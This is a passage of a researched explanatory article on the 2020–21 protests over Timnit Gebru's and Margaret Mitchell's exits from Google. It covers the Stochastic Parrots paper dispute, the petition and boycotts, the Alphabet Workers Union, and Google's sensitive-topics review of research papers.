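# The protests over Timnit Gebru's and Margaret Mitchell's exits from Google, 2020–21

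## Was Timnit Gebru fired from Google, and what was the dispute about?

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who studies the social effects of artificial intelligence. She joined Google in September 2018 and led its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. On 2 December 2020 she left the company in a dispute over a research paper on the risks of large language models, which now underlie most AI chatbots. She says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. Nearly 7,000 people signed a petition in her support. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021.

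Gebru grew up in Addis Ababa in an Eritrean family, came to the United States as a refugee and earned a doctorate in computer vision at Stanford. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini, then at MIT, showed that commercial software for detecting the gender of faces was nearly perfect on white men and highly inaccurate on Black women. Mitchell had moved from Microsoft to Google in 2016 and formed the team in late 2017. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, describes a group of about a dozen members, some of them social scientists, with more independence than Google's other "responsible AI" teams. It mainly did research, but it also persuaded product teams to make changes, such as removing gendered pronouns from Gmail's suggested replies.

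Google's staff had protested before. In 2018 employees pressed the company to abandon Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with machine learning. That November thousands of employees, including Gebru, walked out over Google's treatment of women after news of a $90 million severance payment to an executive accused of sexual harassment.

### The Stochastic Parrots paper

A large language model learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next word in a sentence or a missing one, and it can produce text the same way. Developers measure its size in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Google's BERT had 340 million, OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, and Google's Switch-C had 1.57 trillion in 2021. These systems already mattered to Google's business. In October 2019, its executives told reporters that BERT was helping the search engine with long queries.

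In September 2020 Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything on the ethics of large language models. Bender had not, so the two decided to write a paper with Mitchell, three other Google researchers and a graduate student. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues used existing literature to address how big is too big for a language model. Mitchell expected readers to find the paper boring. In a 2022 talk about it, also titled *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender called it a survey and position paper with no new data analysis or experiments.

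*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* begins with the expense and carbon emissions of training language models. Bender and colleagues took their figures from a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and others, who estimated that training one model while a program searched for its best design emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The average person accounts for about 5 tonnes a year. In English-to-German translation, a gain of 0.1 on the standard quality score cost about $150,000 in computing. The 284-tonne figure is for an unusual procedure, however. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* gives Strubell's estimate for a single training run of BERT as 1,438 pounds, about two thirds of a tonne, though developers train a model many times before they finish it. Bender and colleagues were just as concerned with fairness, asking whether people in the Maldives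 or flooded parts of Sudan should bear the environmental harm from English models when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

Bender and colleagues also argued that even a huge collection of internet text can be unrepresentative, because each step of collection narrows it. OpenAI gathered the training data for GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, by following links posted on Reddit. Of Reddit's American users in 2016, 67 percent were men and 64 percent were between 18 and 29 years old. Women and girls made up at most 15 percent of Wikipedia's contributors. When filtering pages, the makers of one large data set threw out every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them sexual, and so probably lost many pages that gay and transgender people had written for one another. As a result, they argued, dominant views are more common in the data than in the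 population. No one can check, because the collections are too big to document after the fact, a problem Bender and colleagues call "documentation debt".

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argued that work on large language models took time away from research on systems that capture meaning, and on methods that work with small, carefully chosen data and could serve more languages. In its sample of papers from three leading language-technology conferences since 2018, about 26 percent cited BERT, and much of that work went into beating benchmarks.

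The paper's title comes from its last argument, which is about readers. People look for an intention behind words even when there is none. The paper defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to their probabilities in its training data, but "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot" (stochastic means governed by chance). Harm follows when readers take the output for someone's considered words. Bender and colleagues give the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". They also worried that extremists could fill recruitment forums with invented sympathisers. Their claim that these models understand nothing is the most theoretical part of the paper, and it relies on Bender's earlier argument that training on form alone cannot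 give access to meaning. But most of the harms the paper lists require only fluent, biased text, so a reader can reject that claim and still accept those warnings.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" makes mild recommendations. Researchers should weigh environmental and financial costs before they start, report energy use, and collect only as much data as they can document. They should also consider beforehand how a project might fail, consult the people it could hurt, and put more work into approaches that do not depend on ever larger models.

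### From approval to exit

The authors planned to submit the paper to FAccT, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, whose deadline was 7 October 2020. Google's researchers first needed internal approval, called publication review, for any paper going to a conference or journal. According to The Verge's *Timnit Gebru’s team at Google is going public* (2020), Gebru submitted the paper for review on 7 October and had approval shortly after midnight. She told Google's communications department about the project, and when Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, sent her a glowing annual review that month, she mentioned the draft in her reply. Dean answered that the subject was not his area but he "would definitely learn from reading it".

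Six weeks later, on Thursday 19 November, Megan Kacholia, a vice president, called Gebru into a video meeting at a few hours' notice. She told Gebru to retract the paper or take the Google authors' names off it by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Kacholia said that product leaders and others inside the company had found the work unacceptable, but was vague about why.

Gebru learned what the objections were from her manager, Samy Bengio. Kacholia gave him a document listing the paper's faults and told him to read it to Gebru without sending it, which he did on Thanksgiving Day. According to Gebru's recollection and notes, the document proposed no specific edits. Its objections were that the paper treated topics "casually" and painted too bleak a picture, and that Google had engineered all its own uses of the technology to avoid the pitfalls the paper described. The next day Gebru sent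 a six-page response, titled "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google", and asked for further conversation. She told MIT Technology Review that Kacholia replied on Monday 30 November by asking her to confirm that she had retracted the paper or removed the names.

On 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In the first, she told Kacholia she would take her name off the paper if Google explained who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for the future. Otherwise she would leave, once she had had time to make sure her team was stable.

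The second email went to Brain Women and Allies, an internal mailing list at Google Brain, the AI laboratory that housed her team. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed it in full. Gebru told her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because no one was held accountable for the results. She wrote that only about 14 percent of the organisation's hires that year had been women, and that Bengio, whose own hires were 39 percent women, had no incentive to hire them. She described the order to retract as "silencing marginalized voices" and suggested that outside pressure, such as from Congress, might work better than more documents.

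Kacholia replied the following night that Google could not agree to the conditions. She wrote that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects" because parts of Gebru's message to the list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru, on holiday in Austin, first heard of it when a member of her team wrote to ask whether she had resigned.

Dean wrote to Google's researchers on the morning of 3 December. He said that the paper had been submitted a day before its deadline when the company required two weeks' notice, that it fell short of Google's bar for publication, and that Gebru had set conditions for staying that the company would not meet. He also asked staff not to follow her advice to stop their work on diversity.

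### Dean's objections to the paper

Dean's complaint about notice is the weaker of his two. On 7 December Gebru's colleagues published a letter through Google Walkout for Real Change, the employee group that had organised the 2018 walkout. Citing data they had collected on past reviews, they reported that the vast majority of approvals came right before the deadline, and 41 percent after it. They wrote that two weeks' notice was not a hard requirement. These figures come from people who had taken Gebru's side, but Dean's own email also weakens his complaint, because he acknowledged that the paper "was approved for submission". If somebody approved it too quickly, the reviewer was at least as much at fault as the authors.

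The same letter, quoted in VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020), also said that leadership had given no written feedback and no chance to revise, although the final version was not due for more than a month. FAccT's deadline for final versions was 22 January 2021, eight weeks after the day by which Kacholia wanted the paper withdrawn.

Dean's second objection was to the paper's content. He wrote that it discussed the environmental impact of large models but ignored later research on making them more efficient, and that it raised bias without taking account of recent work to reduce it. MIT Technology Review, which obtained the submitted draft from Bender, counted 128 references, including several to work on shrinking models and cutting their computing costs, and others to work on measuring bias. Those references answer much of his objection about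 efficiency. Dean had a stronger point about bias, because measuring it does not remove it, and even the published version has far more on detecting prejudice in models than on correcting it. He also complained that listing risks without showing developers how to reduce them "misses the mark", in a passage quoted in Information Age's *Google sacks AI expert over research paper*.

But reviewers often find gaps in citations, and the usual fix is to add the missing references. Bender said she was open to doing so. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that reviewers had always checked his own submissions for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review". He was describing only his own experience, and Gebru herself recalled earlier cases in which public relations and policy staff had asked her team to soften its wording. This time, she was surprised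 that nobody would tell her what to change.

FAccT accepted the paper on 22 December. Bender says that the conference's main reviews were complete before the story broke, so the reviewers did not know whose work they were judging. Dean had written that Google's internal review aimed to rival that of peer-reviewed journals, but the conference's specialist reviewers reached the opposite verdict. Acceptance did not oblige Google to lend its name to the paper, and in the public version of his email, quoted by SBS, Dean described the problem as not being "comfortable putting Google affiliation on it". The published paper names four of its seven authors, none with a Google affiliation. Gebru appears under Black in AI, a group she co-founded, and Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether".

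### Resignation or firing

Neither side had published Gebru's email to Kacholia when Data Center Dynamics' *Google AI ethics co-lead says she was fired raising concerns over ethics* reported the exit, so outsiders had to rely on paraphrases, which agree quite closely. Dean wrote that if Google did not meet Gebru's demands, she would leave and "work on an end date". Gebru tweeted that she had asked to negotiate a last date after her holiday. She had therefore offered to leave if her demands were not met, on a date the two sides had not yet agreed.

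Dean treated this as a resignation, saying, "We accept and respect her decision to resign from Google." Gebru told NPR that she obviously had not resigned and that her team had coined the verb "resignate" for what had happened to her. Bengio, her manager, said he was stunned.

John Langford, a machine learning researcher who knew Gebru from her time at Microsoft, argued in his blog post *What is the Right Response to Employer Misbehavior in Research?* (2020) that her exit was a "mischaracterized firing", because resigning is by definition something an employee does and she had not done it. A reader objected that Gebru had said she would resign if Google refused certain demands, and that Google accepted her offer by refusing them. Langford replied that employees often threaten to leave and employers usually try to keep them, so a company that immediately parts with them instead was probably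 looking for an excuse.

The reader's argument has some force, because Gebru had raised the possibility of leaving and could hardly complain that Google took the threat seriously. But she had offered to leave later, after a handover, and Google ended her employment at once. Kacholia also cited Gebru's conduct on the mailing list as the reason for the immediate exit, and an employer that is simply accepting a resignation does not need a reason. "Resigned" would be fair if Google had agreed to discuss a date, but "fired" more accurately describes what Kacholia did.

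The law might define a firing differently. Vice's *Google's firing of an ethics researcher shows the limits* reported that California treats a worker as fired if she announces a resignation date and the employer then dismisses her immediately. Vice did not quote the rule, and as reported it does not quite fit Gebru's case, because she had named no date. Langford doubted that anyone would see an unbiased legal opinion unless Gebru sued. Simonite's account, six months after the exit, mentions no lawsuit by Gebru and no ruling by a court or agency, and Google still maintained that she had resigned.

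### Who decided, and why

Dean wrote that he and Kacholia had made the final decision about the paper. It is unclear who first objected to it, or why managers responded to Gebru's resistance by removing her when they could have foreseen the publicity. Gebru said she could not imagine Dean starting the dispute. She suspected certain vice presidents but did not name them.

Many of Gebru's supporters thought the motive was commercial. Search, which used BERT, brought Google $26.3 billion in a single quarter of 2020, and an employee who knew the review process told Simonite that resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising. Kacholia's mention of product leaders fits this explanation, as does the claim in her document that Google's own products avoided the pitfalls the paper described. But the paper was modest, which counts against the explanation. It repeated published criticisms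 and dealt with OpenAI's GPT-3 as well as BERT. Dean himself had also encouraged Gebru to think about the technology's possible downsides.

Others suspected that Google's other responsible AI teams, which had closer ties to its products, felt Gebru was encroaching on their work. In September 2020, two of those teams joined a meeting of 40 employees on the future of language models, but nobody had invited Gebru's team. This explanation is a guess, and no one has put forward a document or a named witness to support it.

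The petition's signatories called the exit retaliation. Gebru had criticised Google's treatment of women and Black employees since her first months there, and in an earlier dispute she and a colleague had hired lawyers who threatened to sue the company. Leslie Miley, a former Google employee, told Allyn (2020) that he did not believe Google would have treated a white man the same way. The best evidence of retaliation is Kacholia's reply, in which she cited Gebru's email to the women's list as grounds for ending her employment sooner. However, Gebru sent that email twelve days after the order to retract the paper. It may explain why her exit came so quickly, but it cannot have caused the dispute over the paper, which perhaps arose from the older grievances.

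Some colleagues blamed Gebru's manner. One anonymous Google researcher told Simonite that her behaviour was "very far outside the norm" and described an argument in the summer of 2020. A colleague had posted enthusiastically about a new text generator, and Gebru had replied with a warning about racist and sexist output. When others carried on without mentioning her comment, she accused them of ignoring her. The researcher thought such scenes made people avoid her or avoid certain subjects. Gebru agreed that the argument had become heated but said it had forced attention to how women at Google were treated. Google told Simonite that managers had withheld their feedback on the paper partly because they feared she would spread it around the company. Some who thought she had behaved badly for a corporate researcher still considered Google's response clumsy.

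## Who joined the protest, what did they demand, and who objected?

The protest began on Twitter, where Gebru wrote on 2 December 2020 that Google had "immediately fired" her for her email to Brain Women and Allies. She named Dean as the person responsible. Supporters adopted the hashtags #ISupportTimnit and #BelieveBlackWomen, the second a call to trust her account over Google's. Alphabet Workers' *Google's targeted firing of Timnit Gebru* (2020) includes an account of the coverage by Bruce Hahne, a former Google employee who wrote a newsletter for people hoping to reform the company. He counted three waves, which followed her tweets, Platformer's publication of her email, and the appearance of a petition.

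Civil rights groups joined the protest within days. Data for Black Lives, an advocacy organisation, issued a statement of concern, and Sherrilyn Ifill of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund called the situation "a disaster". On 8 December Gebru shared the Bold Prize, a crowdfunded award for Black women, with two former Pinterest employees who had also spoken out against racism.

### The petition

Google Walkout for Real Change published "Standing with Dr. Timnit Gebru" on the blogging site Medium. The post demanded that Dean, Kacholia and the others behind the decision on the paper meet the Ethical AI team and explain that decision. It also demanded that Google's leaders tell the public why they had ordered the authors to withdraw their work, and that Google Research make "an unequivocal commitment to research integrity and academic freedom", with clear guidelines on how it would review papers.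 It did not ask Google to take Gebru back.

Kahn (2020), in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher*, reported that more than 1,400 people had signed by the morning of 4 December, nearly 600 of them at Google. About 10 December, People of Color in Tech (2020) reported 2,278 signatures from Google employees and 3,114 from outsiders. On 15 December, MIT Technology Review reported over 2,600 from employees and over 4,300 from outsiders. The final figures were 2,695 and 4,302, so nearly everyone who signed did so in the first two weeks, and few people signed later, even when Google fired Mitchell in February.

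To sign, people outside Google had to email their names and affiliations, preferably from a work address, while Google's staff used an internal page. Two well-known Stanford figures signed: Dan Jurafsky, who studies language technology, and Marietje Schaake of the university's Cyber Policy Center. In The Stanford Daily's *In solidarity with Dr. Timnit Gebru* (2020), two students pressed the university's AI institutes to speak up too, noting that Google helped fund them.

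The 2,695 Google signatories were equal to about 2 percent of the direct employees of Alphabet, Google's parent. Alphabet had a workforce of about 260,000, more than half of them contractors, according to Tech Brew's *For Almost a Year, Google Workers Organized in Secret* (2021). The 2018 walkout had been much larger, with 20,000 people. But the signatories were publicly opposing their own managers over one colleague, and Gebru told MIT Technology Review that she worried Google would retaliate against them.

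Hahne thought the petition was too polite. Its demands amounted to "Google, do better", he wrote, and he did not believe the company would reform itself unless someone else made it harder to refuse. He suggested a shareholder lawsuit, warnings to students at historically Black colleges, and pressure from members of Congress. He also saw no public support from any labour, women's or minority group inside Google, and guessed that former employees were running the petition. Silicon UK's *Support Grows For 'Fired' Google AI Expert* attributed the Google Walkout account to both current and former staff.

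### The letters of 16 December

The Ethical AI team asked for much more than the petition had. On 16 December Alex Hanna, a researcher on the team, sent a six-page letter on its behalf to Dean, Kacholia and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet. According to *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher* (Eidelson and Bergen, 2020), the team wanted Google to offer to take Gebru back "at a higher level" and to remove Kacholia from the team's reporting line. It also wanted apologies to Gebru from Kacholia and Dean, a public commitment to academic integrity, and racial literacy training for managers.

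The team complained that Kacholia had dismissed Gebru without going through Bengio, Gebru's direct manager. NPR's *Google AI Team Demands Ousted Black Researcher Be Rehired And Promoted* (2020) adds that the researchers asked Google to stop calling the exit a resignation and to promise not to punish anyone who had supported Gebru. They feared that managers would sideline her supporters without firing them. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labour law at private companies, had recently accused Google of illegally firing workers involved in union organising.

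The letter's most ambitious demand was that the team be free to do research that went against Google's "short-term interests and immediate revenue agendas". Universities promise their staff something like that freedom, but few companies do. Google could easily have apologised or changed a reporting line, but granting this demand would have meant funding and publishing research that might hurt its own sales. It is unclear how many of the team's dozen or so members wrote the letter. Google did not respond to NPR's request for comment.

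Nine Democrats in Congress wrote to Pichai on the same day. Representative Yvette Clarke and Senator Ron Wyden led the group, which included Senators Elizabeth Warren and Cory Booker. Alphabet Workers' *Continued repercussions from Google's firing of Dr. Timnit Gebru* lists their three concerns as bias in large language models, corporate influence over AI research, and Google's lack of diversity. They asked Pichai for a concrete plan on each, for Google's current policy on reviewing research, and for details of its investigation into Gebru's exit. Clarke's bill, the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, would have made large companies assess some of their algorithms.

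Neither Google nor the lawmakers appear to have published a reply. Six months later, Booker, Wyden and three other senators wrote to Alphabet again to request a racial equity audit, a review of how its products and workplaces treated people of colour. They cited Gebru's dismissal and wrote, "We can no longer rely on promises", according to The Hill's *Senate Democrats urge Google to conduct racial equity audit*. Clarke and nine other House members followed with a similar letter.

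### Pedro Domingos and the disputes on Twitter

Gebru's most prominent critic was Pedro Domingos, a retired professor of computer science at the University of Washington. He was already in a separate argument over ethics reviews at NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, which he had objected to in early December. NeurIPS had begun asking authors to describe the social effects of their work, and it allowed reviewers to reject a paper on ethical grounds. GeekWire quotes his tweet: "How do we guard against ideological biases in such reviews?"

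The argument moved to the conference's recent change of name and then to Gebru. Domingos tweeted that she "was creating a toxic environment within Google AI" and that Google had not fired her. On 11 December he also called her and her defenders "deranged activists" and described the then unreleased Stochastic Parrots paper as "seriously flawed". Gebru answered three times that day. She pointed him to her team's denial that she had resigned and told him he did not seem interested in facts.

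Domingos soon faced criticism from others in his field. Katherine Heller, who chaired diversity and inclusion at NeurIPS, told him he was violating its code of conduct. The leaders of his old department objected to his use of the word "deranged" and to his "belittling individuals and downplaying valid concerns over ethics in AI", though one of them said he was within his rights to tweet. He accused them of "cowering before the Twitter mob". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought it "absolutely essential" to consider the ethics of research but found it hard to dispute what Domingos had said about online attacks.

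In Quillette's *Beating Back Cancel Culture* (2021), Domingos called the NeurIPS rules "ideological litmus tests" and said that "a small mob of social-justice radicals" had tried to ruin him for opposing them. He did not name the woman he described as the mob's leader, but his description fits Anima Anandkumar, not Gebru. Anandkumar, of Caltech and the chip maker NVIDIA, had argued with him about the conference's name. He wrote that she had called him a "shameful bigot" and posted lists of people who liked or shared his tweets. Anandkumar publicly apologised and closed her account, citing her safety. The episode supports his complaint about intimidation but is not evidence about how Gebru behaved at Google.

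Whether Domingos was right about ethics reviews does not depend on his claims about Gebru, for which he had no apparent inside knowledge. His two positions are somewhat in tension, because he defended "the free exchange of ideas" against a conference's reviewers but took Google's side in a dispute that began when the company ordered researchers to withdraw a paper. He could reply that an employer may choose what is published under its name, while a conference serves a whole field. But the order made it harder for the authors to share their ideas with other researchers.

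Gebru and several of her defenders said that Domingos and Michael Lissack were harassing them. In early 2021 Goforth reported in *Men in tech are harassing Black female computer scientist* that Domingos had tweeted at or about Gebru dozens of times since 11 December, sometimes after a week or more of silence. Gebru once told him to "go fuck yourself". Domingos told Goforth that Gebru had started the quarrel, that she and others had defamed and harassed him, and that he had a right to defend his name.

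Lissack, a former whistleblower and member of an academy of cybernetics, went much further, tweeting about 2,000 times in roughly a month. The tweets were nearly always about this dispute and often tagged Gebru and Bender. One person said that after she blocked him, he began emailing her screenshots of her own tweets. Gebru called his conduct stalking, and Twitter suspended his account. Lissack said his only aim had been to show that the Stochastic Parrots paper was "a poorly written advocacy piece", and that people had downloaded his critique more than 4,000 times.

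Goforth plainly sympathises with Gebru, but that does not change the number of tweets. The charge is stronger against Lissack than against Domingos, because Lissack sent so many and reportedly emailed someone who had blocked him. Domingos was hostile and persistent, and his advice in Quillette to "mock them mercilessly" does not suggest that he wanted the quarrel to end. But in his case Goforth documents a public argument in which both sides used insults.

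### Resignations, refusals and the case against boycotts

Few people left Google in protest. David Baker, a director of engineering who worked on user safety, resigned in January 2021 after more than 16 years. KEYT's *Two Google employees quit over AI researcher Timnit Gebru's exit* reported that he wrote that Gebru's departure had "extinguished my desire to continue as a Googler". Vinesh Kannan, a software engineer, left after six months. According to TPInsights' *As Google Attempts to Make Amends with HBCUs, Engineers Quit*, he said Google's mistreatment of Gebru and April Curley had crossed "a personal red line I wrote down when I started the job". Curley, a Black recruiter who left Google in September 2020, accused the company that December of discriminating against her.

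Bengio was the most senior of those who left, but he did not say he was protesting. He had publicly supported Gebru in December, and in February Google took the Ethical AI team away from him in a reorganisation. He resigned on 6 April to pursue other opportunities. His farewell email mentioned neither Gebru nor Mitchell (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021, *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group*). Given the timing, his resignation was probably connected to their exits, though his reduced role would have been reason enough to leave.

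Academics had less to lose, and several refused Google's money or invitations. Luke Stark of Western University in Ontario had applied in November for a grant to study how companies use AI to detect emotions, partly because he admired Google's ethics team. Google offered him $60,000 on 10 March 2021. He declined "in solidarity with Drs. Gebru and Mitchell", according to KTVZ's *Google wants to give researchers money*. Google said it had made more than 6,500 such grants in 15 years and that nobody had turned one down before. Stark acknowledged that many researchers could not afford to do the same, but his department had enough money without the grant.

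Vijay Chidambaram of the University of Texas at Austin, who had received $30,000 from Google in 2018, said he would take no more "from a company that treats its employees in this manner". Hadas Kress-Gazit, a roboticist at Cornell, and another academic stayed away from an invitation-only Google robotics event in March. In December, some computer scientists had already begun refusing to review Google's papers.

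In early March 2021, a little over a week after Mitchell's firing, the executive committee of FAccT, the conference that had accepted the Stochastic Parrots paper, suspended Google's sponsorship. Google had sponsored the conference every year since 2018. Michael Ekstrand, a sponsorship co-chair, told VentureBeat that Google's support "would not be in the best interests of the community". Gebru had co-founded the conference, but Ekstrand said she took no part in the decision. DeepMind, another Alphabet company, remained a sponsor. Widening NLP, a group for underrepresented researchers in language technology, also ended Google's sponsorship of its work, as did Black in AI and Queer in AI.

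Some campaigners tried to dissuade students from working for Google. HBCU 20x20, a job network for students at historically Black colleges, ended its partnership with Google in December and advised students not to work there. Curley's account prompted that decision more directly than Gebru's exit did. After Mitchell's firing, the group No Tech For Tyrants launched a student pledge, *Stop the Tech-Talent Pipeline! #RecruitMeNot until Google meets accountability demands*, whose signatories promised not to work for Google until it met the petition's three demands. The pledge drew 719 supporters, too few to have much effect on hiring at a company of Google's size.

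John Langford believed that Google had fired Gebru but opposed collective boycotts. He argued in *What is the Right Response to Employer Misbehavior in Research?* that refusing to review Google's papers would punish researchers who had no part in the decision, many of whom were supporting Gebru at some risk to their jobs. Conferences are non-profits, he added, so those that rejected Google's money would have to charge everyone more or cut grants to students and diversity programmes. He was more worried that companies would respond to ostracism by keeping their research secret. He preferred to let the job market punish Google, since good researchers would go to employers that let them publish.

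Langford was right about who loses when a conference turns down sponsorship, since FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy* says sponsors' money subsidises places for doctoral students and travel for people from disadvantaged groups. He also had a stake in the question, as president of ICML, a major machine learning conference that remained open to Google's sponsorship in 2021. But his objection has little force against Stark, who gave up his own money, or against Baker and Kannan, whose resignations were the kind of consequence he preferred. It is also weaker for FAccT than for a general conference, because one could reasonably doubt whether a conference on accountability should advertise a company that had just removed two of the conference's organisers from their jobs.

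FAccT still accepts corporate sponsors, at prices from $10,000 to $75,000, but members of its steering committee can now object to any sponsor. Two objections force a vote.

### Did the affair create the Alphabet Workers Union?

The Alphabet Workers Union went public on 4 January 2021, a month after Gebru's exit, but its organisers had started much earlier. According to the union's own history, which does not mention Gebru, employees formed local committees and held weekly lunches after the 2018 walkout. They contacted the Communications Workers of America, a large national union, after Google fired four activists whom colleagues called the Thanksgiving Four. The two groups met in January 2020 to plan a union at Alphabet, and recruitment continued quietly through the pandemic.

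Organisers had planned to launch the union later in 2021 but moved the date forward because of Gebru's exit, according to Michigan Public's *Google Workers Speak Out About Why They Formed A Union* (2021). In their launch text, reprinted in Socialist Project's *Google Workers Launch New Union*, the workers said that Google had fired her "for no reason whatsoever" and that thousands of employees were outraged. Gebru had called for a union at a research workshop in December, as protection against retaliation, and Mitchell became a member. The workers organised in secret, which may explain why Hahne saw no labour group at work in the first week of the protest.

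The union's membership rose from about 230 to about 535 in the first two days and passed 600 by the end of the week. It was a "minority union", open to employees and contractors in the United States and Canada but with no legal power to make Alphabet negotiate over pay. The first members to win bargaining rights were Google Fiber retail workers in Kansas City, who voted 9 to 1 to unionise in March 2022, as Fortune (2022) reported. They were formally employed by a contractor.

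The union is still active, mostly on matters far from research ethics. The Alphabet Workers Union (2026) said that in April 2026 the National Labor Relations Board found Google had broken the law by refusing to bargain over people who worked on its contracts through the consultancy Accenture. In July, union members delivered a petition to Pichai's office calling for guaranteed severance and other protections against layoffs. KQED's *4,500 Google Employees Demand Job Security Amid Big Tech Layoffs* (2026) put Google's workforce at more than 190,000. The signatories, who were not necessarily union members, made up a little over 2 percent of the workforce, about the same share as had signed in support of Gebru.

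## How did Google respond, and why did it fire Margaret Mitchell?

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, wrote to all staff on 9 December 2020, a week after Gebru's exit. He said he was sorry that it had "seeded doubts" and led some employees to question their place at Google. He wrote that Google had to accept responsibility for the unhappy departure of "a prominent Black, female leader with immense talent". He also promised to review what had led to her departure and to consider "everything from de-escalation strategies to new processes". The Verge's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai apologizes for Timnit Gebru controversy* (2020) printed the memo in full.

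Pichai did not mention the paper or the order to retract it. He also did not call the exit a firing or a resignation, as CBS News' *Google CEO Says Company Will Review Abrupt Exit Of AI Scholar* (2020) pointed out. He wrote that he and Dean were committed to the review, although Dean had already published a note explaining why the paper fell short of Google's standards.

Gebru rejected the apology the same day. NPR's *Google CEO Apologizes, Vows To Restore Trust After Black Scientist's Ouster* (2020) reports that she told Google not to portray her as an "angry Black woman" who needed de-escalation strategies. Pichai may have meant that managers should learn to calm disputes, but he did not say whose behaviour he had in mind. Gebru thought he was sorry for "how it played out" and not for "what we did to her". In Axios's *Google CEO's memo on AI expert's ouster draws fire*, Ifeoma Ozoma, who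 had raised her own complaints before leaving Pinterest, said that Pinterest had issued almost the same memo after she left.

### The sensitive topics review

Google had begun to tighten its control over research papers months before the dispute, as Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020) revealed on 23 December. Its ordinary publication review looked for problems such as leaked trade secrets. In June 2020, according to three employees, Google added a sensitive topics review, which required researchers to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before working on subjects such as software that analyses faces or emotions, or that sorts people by race, gender or political affiliation. The list included dozens of other subjects, among them the oil industry, China, Israel, COVID-19, religion, self-driving vehicles and bias in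 Google's own services. Google explained on an internal web page that even "seemingly inoffensive projects" could now raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues.

Reuters found at least three papers whose authors Google had asked not to cast its technology in a negative light. A senior manager told the authors behind one, on systems that recommend videos and other content, to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide the real challenges. The authors then removed every reference to Google's products, including YouTube. Their draft had warned that recommendation systems could spread disinformation and cause political polarisation, but the published version said instead that they could promote accurate information and fairness. Another paper, on understanding a foreign language, toned down a remark about mistakes by Google Translate.

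Mitchell told Reuters that there was "a serious problem of censorship" if Google stopped researchers from publishing for reasons unrelated to scientific quality. Reuters could not establish whether the Stochastic Parrots paper had gone through the sensitive topics review. The complaint in Kacholia's document that the paper was too bleak resembles the request for a positive tone, but that does not show that the same people were involved.

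### The edits to Nicholas Carlini's paper

The third paper is the best documented, because one of its authors described what the lawyers had changed. "Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models", by Nicholas Carlini and others, showed that a language model can reproduce parts of its training text, including personal data and a page from a Harry Potter novel. The authors and Google's reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails about it before publication in December 2020. A draft had explained how such leaks might infringe copyright or violate European privacy law, and the authors removed those passages after the review.

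Reuters' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* quoted an email that Carlini sent to hundreds of colleagues on 8 February 2021. He wrote that company lawyers had made the authors change "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". The lawyers had also, he said, made them delete the words "breach" and "sensitive", references to Google's technology, and the finding that the model leaked copyrighted text. Carlini called the edits "deeply insidious" and wrote that when a lawyer made academics soften their worries, it was "very much Big Brother stepping in".

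Google denied that its lawyers had tried to control the paper's tone. It said it had no objection to the subject and had edited the paper thoroughly because the authors had used some legal terms inaccurately. That could explain the removal of "breach", which has a legal meaning, and of passages about copyright and privacy law. But "concerns" and "dangers" are ordinary words, and replacing them with milder ones mainly affects the tone. Google let the authors publish their main result, but the lawyers seem to have made the problem sound less serious.

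Dean defended the principle of reviewing papers that carry Google's name. He told staff in February that he wanted "responsible AI and ethical AI investigations", including studies of the technology's environmental impact. But he objected to researchers citing figures "off by close to a factor of a hundred" while ignoring better figures and Google's efforts to cut emissions. He was probably referring to the 284-tonne estimate in the Stochastic Parrots paper. Gebru defended the citation and told Reuters that Google looked bad for being so defensive.

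A company has good reason to check the accuracy of research it publishes, and Dean had a fair point if the figure was that far out. But specialists are more likely than lawyers or public relations staff to catch such an error, and they can ask the authors to correct it. Dean himself acknowledged in December that "too many checks and balances can become cumbersome".

### Mitchell's lockout and firing

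Mitchell stayed at Google after Gebru's exit and criticised the company openly. In a public letter she wrote that racism and sexism seemed to have fuelled the firing, and that Gebru deserved an apology. Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* reports that she had also complained to Dean about her own treatment, at a lunch meeting in late 2018. She told him that colleagues left her off emails and meeting invitations, and that she had been denied a promotion because of vague complaints about her personality. Dean disputed that this had anything to do with her gender.

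In January 2021 Mitchell wrote a script to search her work email. Sources inside Google told Simonite that Mitchell wanted to retrieve notes she had kept on incidents she considered discriminatory. A source told Axios that she was looking for examples of discrimination against Gebru (*Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry*, 2021). A source told Bloomberg that she was also sending emails between her and Gebru about discrimination to a personal Google Drive account and other email addresses.

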